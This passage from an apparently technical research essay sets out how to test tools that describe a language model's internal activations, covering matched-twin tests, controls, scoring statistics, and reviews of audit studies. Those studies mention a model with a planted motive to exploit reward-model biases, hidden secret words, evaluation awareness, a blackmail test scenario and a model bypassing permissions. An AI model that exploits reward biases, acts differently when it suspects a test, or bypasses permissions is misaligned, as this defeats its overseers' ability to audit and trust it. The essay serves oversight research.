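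The tester should therefore find out when the answer settles before choosing where to read. For a single forward pass, the tester can train a probe for the target's output at each layer and read only at layers where the probe predicts that output on problems the target gets wrong. For a model that reasons over several steps, the tester can cut the reasoning short at different points, force an answer, and find the earliest point after which the answer stays the same. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe did this with their latent reasoning models, the answer on arithmetic became stable after about 23 to 69% of the reasoning steps, depending on the model. On two sets of logic puzzles, it was almost always stable before the first step, which agrees with what Aswal and colleagues found when they removed Coconut's vectors.

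AObench includes a task that avoids part of this problem. The explainer has to predict which option the target would choose on a multiple-choice question if someone interrupted its reasoning and made it answer immediately. The label is the target's answer at that point, which may differ from its final answer.

### Errors that a reader could predict

Many mistakes are predictable from the question. One problem in the mathematics study was to find the least positive integer *n* such that 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite. The correct answer is 6, but Gemma wrote 561. The autoencoder's description included the phrase "the smallest composite number which is a pseudoprime", and 561 is the smallest Carmichael number, a well-known kind of pseudoprime. The description therefore seems to explain an otherwise baffling answer.

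However, Claude Opus 4.7 easily guessed the same mistake from the problem and the wrong answer, without seeing the description. When the researchers had Gemma invent descriptions from the same information, three out of ten mentioned Carmichael numbers. So the explainer could also have guessed the mistake, provided it could recover the problem and anticipate the output.

The researchers also edited the mistake out of the description, rebuilt an activation from the edited version, and steered Gemma along the difference between the two reconstructions. Gemma's answer changed to 6, but vectors made in the same way from other problems also corrected this answer 17% of the time. Across 65 promising cases, steering with a problem's own vector corrected 11 answers, and steering with a vector from another problem corrected 10. Simply disturbing the activation seems to have been enough in many of these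 cases. Without the vectors from other problems as a control, the 561 example would have looked like strong evidence that the description had identified the cause of the error.

To filter out the most predictable errors, the tester can give each problem to a strong text-only reader, ask what mistake a model is likely to make, and drop the items where the reader guesses right. This filter is incomplete if the explainer is a copy of the target. The test keeps only errors that the target makes almost every time, so a copy given the same problem as text will make them too. An explainer that recovered the whole problem and attempted it in the same way would give the target's wrong answer without having read that answer from the activations.

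An explainer built from a different model is less likely to share the target's mistakes, though it may still share common ones. If the only available explainer is built from a copy of the target, the tester can give it the problems as text, without activations, and keep those where it doesn't reproduce the target's error. Some problems will probably remain, because the explainer's training may have changed how it answers them.

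## Running the test: controls, scoring and a worked example

Even with verified mismatch cases, a tester can get a misleading result by adjusting the test after seeing the explainer's answers. If the explainer fails on ten items, the tester can easily find reasons to discard them. Trying five wordings of the question and reporting only the best one also inflates the score. The tester should therefore settle everything that could change the score before the explainer reads any test activations.

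### The order of work

The tester first sets aside some development pairs for choosing the question's wording, the layer, the token positions and the number of samples. These pairs don't count towards the score. For every other pair, the tester writes down the answer that fits the stated task and the answer that fits the latent state, then freezes the list. After that, the tester should remove a pair only if its verification turns out to be faulty, and should report how many were removed.

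The question should also be worded exactly the same way in the mismatch case, its twin and every control that includes a question, because a small change in wording can alter an explainer's output.

The explainer also has to stay the same throughout the test. Every score that Bazzani and Mossing tracked for their autoencoders improved over the first 100 rounds of training. After that, the scores for silent mathematics and for identifying the dates of book excerpts fell, even though the reconstruction reward kept rising. If a tester tries several checkpoints on the test items and reports only the best score, that score is therefore partly due to luck.

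An explainer trained only on the original model is a safer choice than one retrained on the fine-tuned target, because retraining can make the explainer worse at reporting the target's internal state. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva trained separate oracles on the original model and on several Taboo targets. On targets that had learned to give hints and had trained only on Taboo data, the oracle for the original model named the secret word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a target with a different secret and 35% for oracles trained on a target with the same secret. A probe could still find the word inside the same-secret oracles far more often than chance, so the information had reached them but was often missing from their answers.

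The tester then runs the explainer and all the controls on every mismatch case and every twin, mixes the answers together and removes their labels to keep graders from favoring the explainer over a control. Graders record only which feature or motive each answer names. A script later compares their records with the frozen list, so graders don't need to know whether an answer is right. The tester should report results for mismatch cases and twins separately, because averaging them hides the difference the test is meant to measure.

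### What each control removes

The easiest control to run is to ask the explainer the same question without inserting any activations. If the answer is still right, it came from the wording of the question or from the explainer's training.

Jakkli and colleagues' experiment on censored knowledge shows why controls matter. They studied a Chinese language model that knows about politically sensitive events but evades questions about them. The explainer, called an oracle, was a further-trained copy of the same model, so it knew the same facts. It did as well without activations as with them, and on some topics it revealed more without them. An ordinary copy of the model that read only the conversation also did about as well. Training the oracle to answer all sorts of questions had apparently weakened its tendency to censor. Without these controls, the oracle would have seemed to extract hidden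 knowledge from the target model.

An explainer that always received activations in training may answer strangely when given empty placeholders, simply because the input is unfamiliar. A second control avoids this problem by inserting activations from another item, so the input looks normal but lacks the relevant state. This exposes answers that the explainer tends to give regardless of the input. When Blasi Núñez and colleagues ran this kind of check on their Taboo models, "book" appeared in 40% of the explanations for Qwen2.5-7B targets that had a different secret word.

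The replacement activations have to come from a target in a different state or from an unrelated text. In the flight example, "the airline" is the right answer for every mismatch case, so activations from another mismatch case would still encode that answer.

The text-only control gives a strong language model the prompt, the reply and the question. If an agent uses the explainer as a tool, the control should be the same agent without the tool. Karvonen and colleagues did this when they had a language model predict whether a given prompt edit would change a target model's behaviour. One version saw only the transcript, while others were also allowed up to five calls to an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder (a tool that breaks an activation into many labelled features). None of the tools improved the predictions for either of the two targets. The tools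 changed individual predictions, but the helpful and misleading outputs cancelled out.

Karvonen and colleagues also barred the predictor from running edited prompts itself, so that it couldn't find the answer by experiment. An agent in a mismatch test needs the same restriction.

The reconstructed-prompt control repeats the two-step experiment of Li and colleagues, in which an inversion model recovers text from the activations and another model answers from that text alone. But the reconstruction may contain information that the prompt did not. Li and colleagues considered this unlikely in their own experiments because they had trained the inversion model to reproduce text exactly. The risk is greater when fine-tuning has changed the target's weights. If the inversion model wrote "Choose Calder Air" where the prompt said "Choose the cheapest flight", the control would succeed because the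 reconstruction included the latent state. The tester should therefore compare the reconstructions with the real prompts before treating a high score as evidence of text inversion.

A final control is to train another copy of the model on the explainer's questions and answers, with the text in place of the activations. Otherwise the explainer may score higher than an ordinary chat model merely because it has practised answering short questions in a particular format. Li and colleagues trained such a copy on LatentQA and gave it their reconstructed snippets. It averaged 0.54 over the six categories of fact, compared with 0.64 for an ordinary model that read the same reconstructions. On athletes' sports it scored 0.39, against 0.76. The extra training seems to have made the model worse at this task, so a tester who used only this control would have underestimated how much can be inferred from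 the text. It is best to test both the trained copy and an ordinary model, and compare the explainer with whichever scores higher.

Bai (2026), in *Prediction, Explanation, or Over-interpretation?*, reports a similar comparison in which an activation oracle had to predict features of a story, such as its length or a character's name, before a model wrote it. For Qwen 2.5 7B, an oracle trained on these questions did about as well as a copy of the model trained to predict its own stories from the prompt. Even an untrained copy that received the activations had some success. A useful addition to the list of controls is therefore to give the activations to the explainer's base model, without the explainer's training, to show how much that training contributed.

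### Earlier controls for probes and saliency maps

Researchers faced the same problem with probes, which are simpler tools. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) examines whether a probe that identifies parts of speech is reading them from a language model's activations or has learned the task itself. The control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random label, which stays the same wherever the word appears. The activations can't contain these labels, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label.

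A small neural network used as a probe scored 97.3% on parts of speech and 92.8% on the random labels. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores *selectivity*, which was 4.5 points for the network and 26.0 for the linear probe. Although the network was slightly more accurate on parts of speech, its accuracy was therefore much weaker evidence about the activations.

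*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task always gives a word like "love" the same label, although it can be a noun or a verb in real text. This makes the control unlike natural language and perhaps too easy. A more recent control keeps the feature that a probe might exploit and randomises only the rest. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching a given state into a model will work. Patching works more often at early positions, so a probe could do well by recognising the position. The control therefore shuffles labels only among states at the same position. The real probes still had a higher AUC than the control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

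Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested tools that highlight the parts of an image that influenced a classifier. They replaced the classifier's learned weights with random ones and checked whether the highlighting changed. For two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, it stayed the same even after all the learned weights had been replaced. Some methods also produced maps much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no classifier, and these maps looked convincing because they followed the outlines of the object in the image. An explainer that works by text inversion can look convincing for a similar reason, because its answer follows the prompt.

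Whether a method passes such a check can depend on the items. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of the random-weights test vary with the images. It proposes using images that contain two objects and comparing a model trained to recognise one object with a model trained to recognise the other. This is essentially a matched twin, with the same input and different weights. Guided Backpropagation passed this version of the check.

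### Grading answers and scoring pairs

On a mismatch case, an answer can report the latent state, the stated task, or neither. If an explainer's wrong answers mostly name the task, it is probably recovering the prompt, whereas scattered errors suggest that it is recovering little. On a twin, the task and the state have the same correct answer, so graders record whether a wrong answer names the hidden motive from the mismatch case or something else.

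Answers that cover both possibilities belong in the "neither" group. If a mention were enough, "The model considers the price and the airline" would count as right on both items of a pair without distinguishing them. This rule excludes the string matching that Li and colleagues used for feature extraction, since it accepts any answer that contains the right word. Bazzani and Mossing had a judge read each description of a Taboo model and make three guesses at the secret word, and counted a success if one of them was right. That is reasonable when there are thousands of possible words, but in the flight test three guesses would cover most of the plausible features.

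Natural language autoencoders need separate treatment because they don't receive a question. Bai checked their descriptions for answers to the story questions and found none for over 95% of the questions. A tester who runs a mismatch test on an autoencoder should expect many "neither" results, and should count wrong answers separately from descriptions that don't mention the subject.

The main result should be the *paired score*, the share of pairs on which the explainer gets both items right. With $n$ pairs, it is

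$$P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i t_i$$

where $m_i$ is 1 if the explainer is right on the mismatch case of pair $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $t_i$ is the same for the twin. An explainer that always names the stated task gets every twin right and every mismatch case wrong, so its paired score is zero. An explainer that always names a hidden motive gets every mismatch case right and every twin wrong, and also scores zero. Both would have an ordinary accuracy of 50%.

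An explainer can still raise its paired score by guessing. Suppose it ignores the activations and randomly names the hidden motive on a share $a$ of items and the task on a share $b$. It gets both items of a pair right with probability $ab$. Since $a + b$ can't exceed 1, this probability is at most one quarter, reached when $a$ and $b$ are both one half. A paired score of 20% could therefore come from guessing alone, depending on how often the explainer gives each answer.

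### Scoring the flight test

Suppose a tester runs the flight test on 100 pairs. In each pair, the same list goes to a copy that chooses by airline (the mismatch case) and a copy that chooses by price (the twin). The explainer is right on 92 twins and 38 mismatch cases. Of its 62 wrong answers on mismatch cases, 55 give price as the basis for the choice and 7 give neither price nor airline.

| | Twin right | Twin wrong | Total |
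|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatch case right | 33 | 5 | 38 |
| Mismatch case wrong | 59 | 3 | 62 |
| Total | 92 | 8 | 100 |

The explainer's overall accuracy is 65%, which would be a poor summary. The paired score is 33%.

With 100 mismatch cases, the accuracy of 38% has a fairly large margin of error. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

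where $\hat p$ is the observed share and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Here it runs from about 29% to 48%. For the paired score, it runs from about 25% to 43%.

Both intervals are valid only if the pairs are independent, which may not be true. Suppose the 100 pairs come from ten fine-tuned copies, each with its own favourite airline, and ten lists per copy. If the explainer gets nearly every list right for some copies and nearly every list wrong for others, the test has closer to ten independent results than a hundred. The interval for 38% would then widen to roughly 16% to 67%. Using more copies with fewer lists each would give a more precise estimate but would require more training.

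Next the tester compares the explainer with its controls. Without activations, it names the airline on 4 of the 100 mismatch cases, and on 2 of these it was also right with activations. McNemar's test, which Li and colleagues used for their comparisons, is suitable here because both conditions cover the same items. It ignores the items where the two conditions agree. The explainer alone was right on 38 − 2 = 36 items, and the control alone on 4 − 2 = 2. If activations made no difference, each of these 38 disagreements would be equally likely to go either way. The test statistic is

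$$\chi^2 = \frac{(36-2)^2}{36+2} \approx 30.4$$

An exact calculation gives a probability of about 5 in a billion for a split at least this uneven. With five controls, the tester should require a probability below 0.01 for each one instead of the usual 0.05 (the Bonferroni correction, which Li and colleagues also applied). The probability here is far below both thresholds.

So the activations matter, but this doesn't show that the explainer read the state from them. It might say "the airline" on a third of all flight lists because it recovers text about flights and associates flights with airlines. Comparing its answers within each pair tests for this, because the two halves have identical text. In the 33 pairs where both answers are right, the explainer named the airline for the mismatch case and not for the twin. It did the reverse in at most 3 pairs, the ones where both answers are wrong.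 Even if it did so in all 3, McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 2 in ten million.

The guessing calculation supports the same conclusion. If all eight wrong answers on twins named the airline, the explainer named the airline on 46 of 200 items and the price on 147. An explainer that gave these answers at the same rates regardless of the state would get both items right on about 17% of pairs, roughly half the observed 33%.

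The explainer therefore distinguishes the two copies on some pairs, but it also answered "the price" on 55 of the 100 mismatch cases. Since 55 of its 147 "the price" answers were wrong, a user who got that answer for a single flight list would have weak grounds for believing it.

### Yes-or-no questions and leading questions

Yes-or-no questions, such as "Does the airline decide the model's choice?", are easier to grade, but explainers are often biased toward one answer, as the Qwen-based oracles were toward "No" on the sycophancy task. *Building Better Activation Oracles* therefore recommends scoring them with AUC, and reports that AUC also depends less than accuracy on how the question is phrased.

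With matched twins, the tester can apply the same idea to pairs by counting those in which the explainer gives "Yes" a higher probability on the mismatch case than on the twin. Random guessing would give 50%. This count shows whether the explainer's output carries any information about the state, but a user who sees only the word "No" can't use that information. The tester should therefore also report accuracy, with a threshold chosen on the development pairs.

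The order of the two options can also affect the result. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an activation oracle whether a model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment, with the options in both orders, and averages the difference between the oracle's scores for the two words. Suppose the oracle adds 2 points to whichever option comes last, and the activations add 0.5 points to "evaluation". The difference is 2.5 in favour of "evaluation" when that word comes last, and 1.5 in favour of "deployment" when the order is reversed. Averaging cancels the preference for the last option and leaves 0.5 in favour of "evaluation".

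Yes-or-no questions also tend to be leading. "Does the airline decide the model's choice?" suggests a possible hidden criterion to the explainer, and "Is the model secretly favouring one airline?" nearly states the answer. A multiple-choice question that lists the airline is also leading, but less so. Leading questions can still help show whether an explainer has any relevant information at all, but an auditor usually won't know which hidden criterion to suggest, so an open question better indicates how the tool would do in practice. If the tester has to use a leading question, the twins and the run without activations will show how often it produces a false alarm.

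### Vague answers and unreliable graders

An explainer can avoid being wrong by giving a vague answer such as "the model is weighing the options". This is true of both flight-choosing copies, so a grader who looks only for false statements would accept it. When Bazzani and Mossing rewarded true claims and penalised false ones throughout an autoencoder's training, its descriptions became vague and hedged, so they moved this reward to a short final phase. Vague answers should stay in the total and count as "neither", because removing them would raise the accuracy of an explainer that gives specific answers only on easy items.

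AObench scores specificity separately, on a scale where 0 is chance. The revised training raised this score from 0.076 to 0.205, so vague answers remained common. More specific answers also give an explainer more chances to be wrong. Invented details became more frequent when Bauer and colleagues first introduced their new questions, though the full set of changes eventually reduced them. A report should therefore give specificity and accuracy scores together.

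Bauer and colleagues found language model graders noisy on open-ended answers and recommend reading a sample of the outputs by hand. The grading rule can also change the result considerably. Bersia and Gaintseva scored their oracles in four ways: whether the answer contained the secret word, whether Claude Sonnet judged the answer close in meaning, the probability the oracle gave the word, and the word's rank among the oracle's candidates. Oracles trained on a target with the same secret scored 35% for containing the word and 51% for closeness in meaning.

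The gap could consist of near misses that deserve credit, but a lenient rule also makes it easier for wrong answers to pass. Their secret words included "moon" and "wave", and an answer like "tides" would be close to both. One way to check a lenient grader is to have it also compare each answer with the wrong target's secret. If it often accepts those pairings, the higher score means little. The probability and the rank don't need a grader, and they can show that the right word was among an explainer's candidates even when it output a different one.

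The flight test is easier to grade because it has only three categories. Two people can label a few hundred answers by hand and compare their labels with each other's and with the language model's. Grading errors that favour the explainer matter most when its true score is low. If a grader wrongly accepts 5% of bad answers, an explainer that never reports the state would score about 5%, while one with a true score of 38% would score about 41%.

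### What the explainer receives

An explainer may fail because the tester has given it too few activations. On their backtracking task, Bauer and colleagues compared the original oracle with an ordinary Qwen3-8B that had the full text. The oracle did worse than the ordinary model with only the last activation, matched it with about 20, and did better with 50. They also found that oracles invented fewer details when given more activations. AObench therefore uses at least 20 positions by default.

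Adding positions also gives the explainer more text to recover. This is a drawback if the mismatch case and its twin have different prompts. It matters much less in the flight test, where both copies process the same list, so recovering all of it would not tell the copies apart.

Averaging activations over a window covers more of a text with less compute, but the best window depends on the state being tested. Bazzani and Mossing found that a wider window made the secret word in Taboo harder to recover. It made signs of an invented record easier to find, until the window extended past the invented passage. The tester can use the development pairs to choose the window, but should then keep it fixed.

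The explainer also receives its own prompt, and it can mistake features of that prompt for features of the target's situation. Bai asked an oracle how likely it was that an interaction was an evaluation. Its stated reasoning included the claim that "the structured format and specific layer mention suggest a controlled environment". These details came from the oracle's own prompt, not the target's input. The prompt names a layer and uses a row of question marks as placeholders for the activations. Bai saw this in an oracle trained on a narrow set of tasks but not in the released oracles, which had broader training.

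This kind of leakage is particularly harmful in tests about evaluation awareness, because an oracle prompt looks like an experiment. It can also affect other tests, for example when mismatch cases have longer prompts than their twins and the tester inserts one activation per token. The number of placeholders alone could then reveal which item is which. The two items of a pair should therefore have the same number of placeholders and the same stated layer.

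### Agreement among repeated samples

Most explainers generate text partly at random, so the same activations can produce different answers. Bauer and colleagues used this to filter out guesses, sampling ten answers for each Taboo item and keeping the item only if at least eight agreed. Without the filter, the oracle's answer was the secret word 46.6% of the time. The filter kept 19.4% of the items, and the agreed answer was right on 94.3% of those. Out of a thousand items, the filter would leave 194 answers, about 183 of them right, compared with 466 right answers without it. The filter suits an auditor who needs to trust individual answers and can accept getting none on most items.

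But the filter may work less well on mismatch cases. An oracle that can't read a Taboo secret has no obvious word to guess, so its guesses tend to vary and the filter removes them. On a flight list, an explainer that can't read the state has an obvious answer, "the price", and may give it ten times out of ten. The filter would keep that answer and could discard less certain answers that name the airline. High agreement on a mismatch case shows only that the explainer is consistent, and an explainer that just repeats the stated task is also consistent.

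A tester who uses the filter should choose its threshold on the development pairs. The tester should then report, separately for mismatch cases and twins, how many items the filter kept and how many of the kept answers were right. An item that the filter removes should count as "neither" in the paired score. Otherwise an explainer could raise its score by giving consistent answers only on the pairs that are easy for it.

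## What a pass or a failure shows

If an explainer passes the flight test with a high paired score and all the controls fail, someone could draw three conclusions. The narrowest is that the explainer can extract the state, meaning its answers follow what the target's activations carry. A stronger conclusion is that the explainer can identify which state influenced the target's behaviour. The third is that the explainer would help in a real investigation, where nobody knows beforehand what to look for and other methods are available.

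A mismatch test supports only the claim about extraction, and only for states like the ones tested. In the flight test, the airline does determine the choice, but the tester established this through the swaps and the patching, before the explainer read anything. An explainer that named any unusual concept it found in the activations would also pass, even if it couldn't tell whether the target had used that concept. To test the claim about influence, the tester needs pairs of cases in which the target represents the same thing but acts on it in only one of them. To test usefulness, the tester has to compare investigators with and without the tool.

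### Why an explainer might fail

A wrong answer on a mismatch case counts against the explainer only if the state was present at the inspected layer and token and the explainer missed it. The target may instead not have been in the intended state, or the state may have been at another layer or token.

The probes used to verify a case can usually distinguish these possibilities. If no probe succeeds anywhere, the target may never have been in the state, or the target may follow the hidden rule without representing that rule. For example, fine-tuning can build a preference for Calder Air into the weights, and the activations might then show only the resulting choice.

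Without a probe, a failure can be hard to interpret. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a simulated scenario in which it could blackmail an engineer, and the model sometimes wrote that it suspected a test. Their autoencoder, applied to 50 random tokens per response, detected this suspicion in fewer transcripts than a grader who read the output. The random tokens might have missed the relevant passage, since the responses were thousands of tokens long, but descriptions of tokens right beside the written suspicion did not mention it either. The suspicion may have been absent from those activations at that layer, or the autoencoder may have failed to describe it.

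### CHIVE and the effects of prompt edits

The most direct evidence on influence and usefulness comes from CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), the automated pipeline used in *Would this change your answer?*. Karvonen and colleagues collected 30 responses from each target model to each of 4,714 prompts, mostly from real user conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 read the responses and flagged unexpected behaviour, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a story. For each behaviour, it also wrote a yes-or-no question that a second model could answer from a single response.

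An agent then ran roughly 10 to 15 experiments per behaviour to look for its cause. Each time, it edited the prompt, collected 30 new responses, and measured how much the share of "yes" answers changed. These experiments supplied claims of the form "this edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points". After filtering, the set for Gemma-3-27B contained 1,294 claims, about half of them true.

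In the prediction task described earlier, agents gave the probability that each of these claims was true. Some agents read only the transcript, while others could also call a tool up to five times. The table gives the AUROC for three models used as predictors.

| What the predictor had | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| Activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
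| Natural language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool improved any predictor, and both kinds of autoencoder made Gemini's predictions significantly worse. With Opus as the predictor, Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of calls and the number of token positions per call. The change in AUROC stayed between −0.012 and +0.004, and every confidence interval included zero. They also found no improvement with a target that reasons in writing or on the full set of 4,433 unfiltered claims. They had Claude Fable 5 work overnight on better prompts and settings for each tool. Poor use of the tools is therefore unlikely to explain the lack of improvement.

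The tool outputs almost always described both the feature of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour itself, but they almost never connected the two. Among 479 claims where the edit did change Gemma's behaviour, a judge found an autoencoder description that explicitly named the feature as the cause in only 3 cases, or 0.6%. Including every token in the transcript, rather than only those the predictor had selected, raised this to 1.2%. Vaguer hints appeared for 47% of the true claims but also for 30% of the false ones, and adding them to the transcript-only prediction changed its AUROC by only 0.001.

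In one example, a user asked what kinds of goals streamers set on Twitch, a video site, without naming a channel. Gemma called a tool with the channel "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of a different tool in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions at that word were about listing famous streamers, and xqc is one. The predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. The descriptions captured an association with the word but not where Gemma had got it.

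The predictors also seem to have treated a missing link as evidence that no link existed, a mistake an auditor could easily make too. When predictors changed their answers after using a tool, most of the changes were towards "this edit has no effect". With the autoencoder, Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on claims where the edit mattered, and rose from 74% to 81% on claims where it didn't.

An explainer could therefore do well on a mismatch test and still be no help in CHIVE. In a fine-tuned target, the planted concept appears nowhere in the prompt, so an investigator can find it by looking for anything that doesn't belong. In CHIVE, the cause is an ordinary part of the prompt. The explainer has to show which of many visible features mattered, so naming them all doesn't help.

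### Whether the result carries over to audits

In their summary for Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, Karvonen and colleagues discuss why real audits may differ from CHIVE. Anyone who can sample from the target could check a CHIVE claim by making the edit, but auditors mostly use these tools where no such check exists. CHIVE's behaviours are also fairly simple, and the more sophisticated behaviour an auditor might study, such as writing code to fool a grader, may be represented more clearly in the activations. Auditors can also focus on cases where a tool's output is unusually specific or surprising.

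Many audit claims are about what a model believed, not what it would do after an edit. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a claim that a model viewed bypassing its permissions as legitimate. But they point out that this is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed them without that belief, which is a claim about the belief's influence on its behavior.

A co-author develops the argument in a comment under the forum version of the summary, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*. The co-author calls CHIVE a fair test and the result a reason to think less of the tools, but argues that they should help most where studying inputs and outputs is impractical. For example, a model might refrain from seriously harming someone because it has recognised that it is being tested. The natural check is making the scenario more realistic,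 but it is hard to write a realistic scenario in which a model could kill a person.

I think these are good reasons not to generalize from CHIVE to audits, but they are not evidence that the tools work in audits. Text-only baselines would help settle this, but Karvonen and colleagues note that most case studies in Anthropic's published audits don't have them. Until such evidence exists, they recommend treating causal claims based on tool outputs as only "suggestive evidence".

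### Whether descriptions show that an influence mattered

In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, a self-published audit of two smaller autoencoders, Sood looked directly for the missing causal link. Sood asked a Qwen model and a Gemma model opinion survey questions, once plainly and once with pressure towards one option, either a user's stated preference or a claim that most people had chosen option C. A trial counted as "swayed" if the answer changed to the favoured option. The autoencoder described the activation at the last token of the pressured prompt, and Sood used a simple classifier to try to recover facts about the trial from the words in the description.

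The classifier recovered the target's answer almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.98. It also recovered the direction of the pressure well (0.81 or higher) where Sood could measure it. But it was barely better than chance at telling whether the pressure had changed the answer (about 0.58 to 0.60), and a classifier that saw only the answer did just as well.

A linear probe on the same activations reached 0.68 when the pressure was a stated preference and 0.86 when it was the supposed majority. At least in the second case, the activation contained useful information that the description left out. The probe may have learned to recognise questions on which the target was undecided, rather than the influence itself. Sood acknowledges that it also had the advantage of training on this exact question.

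Sood suspects the training objective causes the omission, and tested this by adding to each description a sentence stating whether the pressure had worked. The reconstructor rebuilt the activation no better from a true sentence than from a false one. If the sentence doesn't help reconstruction, training doesn't reward the verbalizer for writing it.

The same audit found that a grader can miss evidence that is present in the descriptions. Sood planted an unusual word in every description from a swayed trial, left it out of the others, and had a language model pick the swayed description from each pair. A grader that detected the word would have been right every time, but this one scored 43.0% on the Qwen descriptions and 70.5% on the Gemma ones. So when a grader finds no trace of a state in a description, it may have missed one.

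### Training on measured interventions

If ordinary training doesn't teach an explainer about causes, developers can train it on causes they have measured. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) intervened on a target model, Qwen3-8B, recorded the results, and trained explainers to predict them. In one task, they ran the target on a phrase such as "Paris is the capital of" and replaced some of its activations with ones from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer had to predict whether the target's next word would change and what it would become. In the other task, the explainer predicted how the target's answer to a multiple-choice question would change if a hint such as "Hint: B" were removed.

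The table shows how often each explainer's prediction exactly matched the measured result.

| Explainer | Replacing activations | Removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

This is a sensible remedy, because an explainer that only listed the contents of an activation would do badly on such questions. Li, Guo and colleagues also found that Qwen3-8B was better than Llama at explaining Qwen3-8B, which they attribute to privileged access. The hint task has a simpler explanation, because the explainer receives the question as text, so a copy of the target can answer it without the hint and will usually agree with the target. Li, Guo and colleagues advise checking an explainer's output against more rigorous experiments when the stakes are high.

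Other evidence on privileged access is mixed. Karvonen and colleagues used CHIVE's data to train Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict the effects of prompt edits on themselves and on each other. Neither model predicted the effects on itself better than the other model did.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports the opposite. The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B to answer questions about its own behaviour in a separate "observer" role, partly on questions about prompt edits generated with the CHIVE method. Over five tests of behaviour such as sycophancy and cheating on coding tasks, the observer averaged an AUROC of 0.907. A more capable outside model that read the transcript scored 0.828, and an activation oracle scored 0.796. Two larger models trained on the observer's data scored only 0.684 and 0.647, which the researchers take as evidence that sharing the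 target's weights helps. But both also scored far below the outside model that had no such training, so something besides a lack of access probably lowered their scores. The observer also reads the whole transcript, so its success doesn't show that it could pass a mismatch test.

### Validating readings of evaluation awareness

Auditors often want to know about states that nobody can label, such as whether a model privately suspects it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should strengthen or weaken this suspicion and checked whether the autoencoder's readings changed accordingly. They took 50 random tokens from each of Claude Opus 4.6's responses and counted a transcript as "aware" if a grader found evaluation awareness in any of the 50 descriptions.

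The researchers first compared evaluations with real use. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the autoencoder flagged more than 5% of transcripts, and in 7 of those 10 the model never expressed suspicion in writing. It flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from internal use of Claude Code, a programming tool. Next, the researchers steered the model towards or away from the idea of being tested, and the readings rose and fell as expected on all six evaluations they tried. Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic. The readings fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several differences were within noise.

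These results show that the readings follow something related to evaluation, but they don't clearly show whether that is the target's belief or the content of its prompt. Test prompts and the realistic rewrites both differ from real prompts in their text. An explainer that recovered the gist of the prompt and measured its resemblance to a test would produce the same pattern. Some descriptions fit this explanation. For example, one describes the text as "Consistent with swebench task format", which refers to a well-known coding benchmark. Both of the flagged Claude Code transcripts were conversations about designing evaluations. A tool that responds to the topic of the text would flag them by mistake, though two cases are too few to show much.

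Of the three manipulations, only steering keeps the prompt fixed. But the team made the steering vectors from a prompt stating that the model was being tested, and added them at every layer, including the one the autoencoder reads. So, as in other steering tests of this kind, the autoencoder may only have put the added vector into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate, plausibly, that an explainer with only one activation has less opportunity to draw its own conclusions than one with the whole transcript. They also warn that the readings are useful only for comparing conditions, and that a reading of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time.

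A matched pair of models would be a stronger test. For example, a tester could fine-tune one copy of the model on documents saying that ticket numbers starting with 7 mark tests and those starting with 4 mark real customers, and fine-tune another copy on documents saying the reverse. The two copies should then interpret the same prompt differently. The tester would need to confirm this from their behaviour, then check whether the explainer's readings also reverse.

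### Whether the tool helps an auditor

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested usefulness directly. They gave an auditing agent a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted motive to exploit known errors in the reward model (the model that scores responses during training). Haiku had learned about these errors from documents describing an invented Oxford study that listed 52 biases, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate. To succeed, the agent had to discover that Haiku knew its odd habits exploited such biases.

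Agents with the autoencoder could do this without access to the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. The autoencoder also raised success rates for agents that could search all the training data. In a typical success, an agent asked for a recipe, saw chocolate appear in it, and found a description that labelled this as a known reward-model bias. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. The autoencoder did not help agents that could search only the pretraining data, because they often found the invented study almost immediately. It also didn't significantly increase the number of individual biases agents found.

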